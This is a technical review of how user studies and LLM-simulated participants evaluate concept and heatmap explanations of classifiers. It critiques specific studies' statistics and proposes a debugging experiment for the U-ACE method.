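An explanation can be faithful, leave nothing out and contain no false reports, yet still be useless to the person who reads it. In Piratla and colleagues' study of a scene classifier, U-ACE gave non-zero weights to 20 to 30 percent of 730 concepts, or roughly 150 to 220. If those were exactly the concepts that mattered, recall and precision would be perfect, but few developers would check 150 concepts for one kind of scene. A short list can also be useless if its items are vague. "Texture" may be a true report about a classifier that confuses two fabrics, but a developer couldn't work out from it which photographs to add to the training data. To find out whether people can act on an explanation, researchers have to give it to people and watch what they do.

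### Liking, understanding, predicting and doing

Researchers who report that an explanation helped people may have measured whether people liked it, found it understandable, predicted the model's outputs better with it (simulatability), or did some task better with it, such as finding a fault.

People can like and understand an explanation that doesn't help them predict a model's outputs or find its faults. For example, the wolf-and-husky classifier from the first section looks for snow. Most people would probably like a map that highlights the wolf's face and find it easy to understand, but anyone who believed it would wrongly expect the classifier to recognise a husky on snow, and would never find the fault. A map that highlights the snow is just as easy to understand and helps with both prediction and fault-finding, though it is less welcome because it reveals a flaw. Prediction also doesn't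 require understanding. Given enough time, someone with a spreadsheet of every weight in the network could calculate each output exactly without understanding why the network produced it.

People can also be good at predicting a model's outputs but bad at a task such as finding its faults, or the reverse. If a classifier labels 95 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, someone who names the animal in each one will predict 95 percent of its outputs without noticing that it relies on snow. Someone advised to "try some pictures without snow" could find the fault within a minute but still be unable to predict what the classifier does with sand or pale concrete.

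### Thirty-two concepts or fewer

Ramaswamy and colleagues put the practical limit for a concept explanation at 32 concepts, based on a study in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*. The participants were 125 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each participant saw photographs and one type of explanation for four possible scene classes. Three groups got weighted sums of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth got example photographs instead. Participants in the concept groups marked the concepts they could see in the photograph, and software added up the class scores from their marks. They then chose the class they thought the model had predicted.

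| Explanation | People | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Model's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 25 | 11.6 s | not applicable | 60.0% |

Guessing would give 25 percent in the last column. According to the study's supplement, people in the 32-concept group each saw five photographs instead of ten because the full set was too long and overwhelming. To make up for this, the researchers recruited twice as many people for that group.

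In a second part, participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the model, and chose the one they preferred. Only 6 percent chose 64, while 82 percent chose 8, 16 or 32.

The limit of 32 concepts therefore rests mainly on participants' preferences, with some support from the fall in recognition. Prediction hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and nobody tested it with 64. Recognition fell more between 8 and 16 than between 16 and 32, so 32 is not a clear threshold. About 73 percent of participants preferred 16 concepts or fewer, so the same data could support a limit of 16.

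The prediction figures are also weak evidence of whether people understood the model. For the concept groups, a computer worked out the highest-scoring class from each participant's marks, so the figures mainly measure how well people spot concepts. The researchers also used only photographs for which perfect marks would give the right answer. Even so, the 8-concept group beat the group with example photographs by only 4.8 points, which is less than one standard error with 25 people in each group.

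Thirty-two concepts is still a sensible rough guide for explanations that require people to check every concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers debugging a model may accept longer explanations than their participants did if those explanations match the model more closely.

### How correct an explanation has to be

In an earlier simulatability study, from 2020, Hase and Bansal asked which explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. Ramaswamy and colleagues took much of their study design from HIVE, a 2022 framework for testing visual explanations with people. Also in 2022, Colin and colleagues showed people explanations alongside a model's outputs, then asked them to predict its outputs on new images. According to *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), the tests covered a biased model, a task in which participants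 had no expertise, and a model prone to particular mistakes, and included a group that saw no explanations.

Colin and colleagues found no clear link between an explanation's faithfulness scores and how well people predicted with it. On some datasets, people made worse predictions with explanations that had better scores. But the explanation methods they compared also produce maps that differ in complexity and appearance, and either difference could have hidden an effect of faithfulness.

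Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, removed this problem by varying only the explanations' correctness. They generated wavy curves, added a small peak or valley to each at a random place, and told 200 participants that an AI was sorting the curves into two classes. The class depended only on whether the added feature was a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked where to look, and people needed it because the curves had many other bumps of similar size. For some groups, the researchers moved the heatmap sideways so it covered only part of the feature. Each person practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

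| Overlap between heatmap and feature | People | Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Reducing the overlap from 100 to 70 percent lowered accuracy by 14.6 points (95 percent interval 7.0 to 22.2), or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Reducing the overlap further to 55 percent lowered accuracy by only another 1.9 points, and the data rule out a further loss as large as 10 points. The comparison between 100 and 85 percent was inconclusive.

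An explanation method that improved from 55 to 70 percent correct would have been no more useful to these participants, although its developers could have reported a clear gain. We can't translate these percentages into a score such as comprehensiveness, so nobody knows where current methods fall on this scale. The study also had no group without a heatmap, so we don't know whether the worst heatmaps were useless or drew people away from the right place.

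Individual scores varied widely, which the averages don't show. With a perfect heatmap, fewer than half of the participants (23 of 51) got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, and many others stayed near chance. At least eight people with 85 percent overlap also reached 16, so a slightly misplaced heatmap could still be good enough. With 70 or 55 percent overlap, nobody got more than 15.

People's sense of how well they understood the AI was a poor guide to how well they did. In the 70 percent group, 40 percent of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group predicted little better than chance. Self-ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmap was perfect (0.28 to 0.43), but the correlations were mostly near zero otherwise, so a questionnaire was least informative when the explanations were bad. Of the 23 people who predicted well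 with a perfect heatmap, only 12 named the right pattern, while 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some of those 11 may have learned the right pattern without being able to put it into words.

### When people work with the model

In practice, people usually see a model's answer and have to decide whether to accept it, rather than having to predict it. Baer and colleagues review several experiments of this kind. Deliberately wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. In a task about architectural styles, wrong explanations also made people worse when they later worked alone. Other studies found that explanations led people to rely more on an AI whether or not it was right, though some found that explanations reduced overreliance.

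A faithful explanation can also make people's decisions worse. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) examines cases where a concept bottleneck model gave the right answer but mispredicted some of the concepts it displayed. For participants who could see the concepts but not correct them, each mispredicted concept multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 0.72. If 80 percent would decide correctly with no mispredicted concepts, about 74 percent would with one and 67 percent with two. For participants who could correct the concepts, the factor was 1.12, so the errors made almost no difference.

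The display accurately reported the model's mistakes, and people made worse decisions because of it. Someone who sees a model get a bird's wing colour wrong may understandably distrust it. The difference between the two groups only just reached significance ($p = 0.042$) in an exploratory analysis, so the finding needs to be replicated.

How people make such corrections may also show what they have learned. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts generally corrected fewer concepts as they went on, and so did lay participants when the model had identified the concepts correctly. The paper interprets this as people exploring the model and then correcting only where necessary. This is plausible, but bored people also make fewer corrections, so the decline would be better evidence of learning if participants' decisions stayed good.

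In *When more precision is worse* (2026), concept explanations suggested to some participants that an AI had used the background of a scene as well as the object, but participants did not seem to care. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes explanations will help users notice that a classifier relies on snow in the background.

Researchers can distinguish useful explanations from merely popular ones by checking whether people who find an explanation helpful also judge the model's output correctly. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a study in which 32 people saw photographs of products, a model's verdict on whether each was defective, and an explanation. They said whether the verdict seemed correct and whether the explanation helped. When a person found an explanation helpful, the researchers called it effective if the person had judged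 the verdict correctly and misleading if not. Their own method had the fewest misleading explanations of the three they compared, at 3.1 percent.

The measure still depends heavily on how accurate the model is. Suppose people accept every verdict and call every explanation helpful. A model that is right 95 percent of the time gets 95 percent effective explanations and 5 percent misleading ones, even if every explanation is blank. A model that is right 60 percent of the time gets 60 percent effective and 40 percent misleading. A fair comparison would show people equal numbers of correct and incorrect verdicts from each model.

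### Ratings, and a score that predicts them

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, built an image classifier that predicts from the features of a sparse autoencoder, so that each class score is an exact sum of concept contributions. They asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable concepts were from 1 to 5. For each concept, volunteers saw the ten images that activated it most, usually with a map of the relevant pixels. They rated FaCT's concepts far more interpretable than individual channels of a similar network without the autoencoder. The study measured only how understandable the concepts looked, because volunteers didn't have to use them to predict an output or find a fault.

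The researchers also report that the pixel maps raised ratings, by about half a point for concepts in early layers. But their chart includes only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without the maps, and choosing concepts for their low scores makes some rise likely. With 38 people in ten groups, only about four rated each version of a concept. If a concept deserves a 3 and four people happen to give it an average of 2.5, the next four will probably rate it higher whether or not they see a map, so a fair estimate would include every concept.

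Studies like this take time to run, so the team designed an automatic substitute, the C²-score. It measures whether a concept picks out similar things in different images. Let $S_I$ be the share of the concept's total activation that comes from image $I$, and let $E_I$ describe the highlighted part of that image in the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. The concept's consistency is

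$$\sum_{I\neq J} S_I\,S_J\,\cos(E_I, E_J)$$

and the C²-score subtracts the consistency of a fake concept that highlights random regions. This matters because random regions score about 0.40 when all the images come from one ImageNet class, and almost zero when they come from all 1,000 classes. Without the subtraction, a method whose concepts each belong to a single class would have a large head start.

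For late-layer concepts, the ranking by C²-score correlated positively with the ratings of each of the 38 volunteers. The correlation was above 0.4 for 33 of them and above 0.7 for 20. This is good evidence that the score can stand in for ratings of this kind, at least for the one network tested. But like the ratings, the score doesn't measure whether the classifier uses a concept. A concept that always highlights dogs' muzzles gets a high score even if the classifier ignores muzzles. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested importance separately, by deleting concepts and measuring how far the class score fell.

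### Language models in place of participants

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, automate simulatability instead of ratings. A language model plays the participant and tries to predict the outputs of a text classifier, such as one that infers people's occupations from short biographies. The test has up to three phases:

1. The simulator reads a description of the task and, in most conditions, a list of the concepts that matter most for each class.
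2. It sees some example texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts that mattered for each text. Some conditions skip this phase.
3. It predicts the classifier's outputs on new texts, without explanations, because an explanation of a particular output could give that output away.

The score is the share of outputs that the simulator, GPT-4o-mini, predicts correctly. When the classes had their real names, explanations made no detectable difference. The simulator could already tell a surgeon's biography from a teacher's and seems to have ignored the concepts. When the researchers replaced names like "Surgeon" with labels like "Class_0", explanations clearly helped.

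Accuracy on film reviews isn't directly comparable with accuracy on biographies, so Poché and colleagues use a voting procedure called Copeland's method. They rank the methods by accuracy in each setting (a particular dataset, classifier, random seed and so on) and treat each ranking as a ballot. One method beats another if it is more accurate in at least half of the settings, with ties counting as half a win, and the final order depends on how many other methods each one beats. This procedure ignores the size of each win. Suppose method A scores 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50 in three settings, and B scores 0.88, 0.58 and 0.80. A wins two of the three and ranks first, although B's average is higher by nearly 0.09. The researchers therefore also tested the average differences, most of which were significant.

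Non-negative matrix factorisation ranked first in a comparison across 24,560 settings, which cost about $7 in total. This method describes each hidden state as a sum of a few parts that can add but never cancel. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis tied for second. Two older techniques, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below giving no explanation. Their concepts apparently misled the simulator, and a faithfulness score alone might not have revealed this.

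Poché and colleagues say they have no proof that people would produce the same ranking. Two versions of Gemini 1.5 gave nearly the same ranking as GPT-4o-mini. But language models are trained on much of the same text and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence about people.

Poché and colleagues take their evidence about people from Bombassei De Bona and colleagues, who had seven language models retake an earlier user study. The original participants read explanations of an app's verdicts on whether someone was over the drink-drive limit or whether a chemical was safe, then rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted further verdicts and said how confident they felt. The best language models reproduced six of the study's nine statistical outcomes. They did best on prediction, which is the task ConSim uses, and worst on confidence.

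Six matches out of nine is less impressive than it sounds. If each outcome were either significant or not, coin flips would match at least six about a quarter of the time, and these were the best of seven models. The researchers also required the averages to agree, which makes a chance match less likely. They were cautious about GPT-4o-mini in particular because its answers only partly met the statistical test's assumptions, and they warn that the original study may have been in the models' training data.

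Simulated participants are especially unlikely to reveal overload. A language model can read 200 concepts without getting tired, so it probably wouldn't reproduce the problem that led Ramaswamy and colleagues to cut their 32-concept task in half. Using simulators to screen out poor methods before a study with people seems reasonable, and Poché and colleagues recommend something similar. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) also focuses on early prototypes. It compares how 14 language models and people rate explanations for recommendations on six aspects of quality.

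### When people reward the wrong explanation

Some researchers object that user studies can favour explanations that are plausible but false. For example, participants would probably approve of a map that highlights a wolf's face, even if the model relied on something else in the image. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, argues that explanations should pass tests of faithfulness before participants see them. Otherwise the study may measure only a placebo effect, in which people feel better informed just because they were given an explanation.

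Tasks with a known right answer largely avoid this problem. If participants have to say what is wrong with the wolf classifier, the map of the face will lead them to the wrong answer, even if they like it. Such tasks can also show that explanations don't help. In a study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants failed to detect unknown planted signals with any of the explanations.

They don't make faithfulness tests unnecessary, because people can succeed for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Baer and colleagues describe an image study by Nguyen and colleagues in which participants often did well despite poor heatmaps, probably because they could recognise the images themselves. A fixed list of common words, like the one that matched U-ACE's recall without using the network, might also help people find faults in many classifiers, but it would not explain any of them. Distinguishing such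 a list from an explanation requires a test on the model itself.

Experiments could separate these effects further. In Baer and colleagues' study, the simulated AI always followed the true rule, so a correct heatmap was accurate for both the AI and the task. A correct heatmap for the wolf classifier is accurate for the model but looks wrong for the task. Baer and colleagues propose varying these two kinds of accuracy separately, to see whether people notice flawed reasoning when an explanation reveals it.

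### A debugging study for U-ACE

Piratla and colleagues compared U-ACE with other methods but did not ask anyone to use them. A user study could give each participant eight image classifiers to debug. Four would have a planted shortcut, such as a letter in the corner or a particular background, and the other four would have none. Before the study, the researchers would add each shortcut to other images to confirm that it changes the classifier's predictions. Some shortcuts should be subtle, since people will spot an obvious letter without help.

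Participants would have ten minutes to test each classifier on photographs, which they could edit. They would then either declare the classifier sound or name a fault and supply edited photographs that demonstrate it. They would need to supply the photographs because a classifier may have a real fault that nobody planted, and a participant who finds one shouldn't lose marks.

Each person would get U-ACE's top ten concepts, a rival method's top ten, a random list of ten, or no list. Comparing the random list with no list would show whether any set of words prompts people to look harder, and comparing it with U-ACE's list would show whether U-ACE's particular concepts help. The random list should come from concepts U-ACE reported for unrelated classifiers, so that it contains as many common words as the real one. Participants should not know which kind of list they have.

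Faults found and false alarms have to be scored together. Suppose people given U-ACE's list find three of the four faults but also report faults in two of the four clean classifiers, while people with no list find two faults and report one false alarm. The U-ACE group finds more faults, but subtracting the false-alarm rate from the rate of faults found gives 0.25 for both groups (0.75 minus 0.50, and 0.50 minus 0.25). By this simple measure, the list made people more likely to report a fault but no better at telling faulty classifiers from clean ones.

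The average time people take to find a fault can also mislead if it leaves out the faults they miss. Suppose people have ten minutes to find each fault. With one list, they find an easy fault in two minutes but never find a hard one. With another, they find the easy fault in two minutes and the hard one in nine. Averaged over only the faults found, the second list looks slower, at 5.5 minutes against 2. Counting each missed fault as ten minutes gives 6 minutes for the first list and 5.5 for the second, so the better list comes out ahead.

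A first study with 200 participants should compare U-ACE with O-CBM rather than Y-CBM, because the earlier recall results suggest a larger difference. On the 40 ImageNet classes, U-ACE's top ten included the known feature more often than Y-CBM's by 7.5 percentage points, and more often than O-CBM's by 27.5. If people found a fault exactly when their list included it, the groups' scores would differ by the same amounts. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, close to what Ramaswamy and colleagues saw. The study would then need about 175 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference from Y-CBM. For O-CBM, about 50 per group would be enough even if people got only half of the expected benefit.
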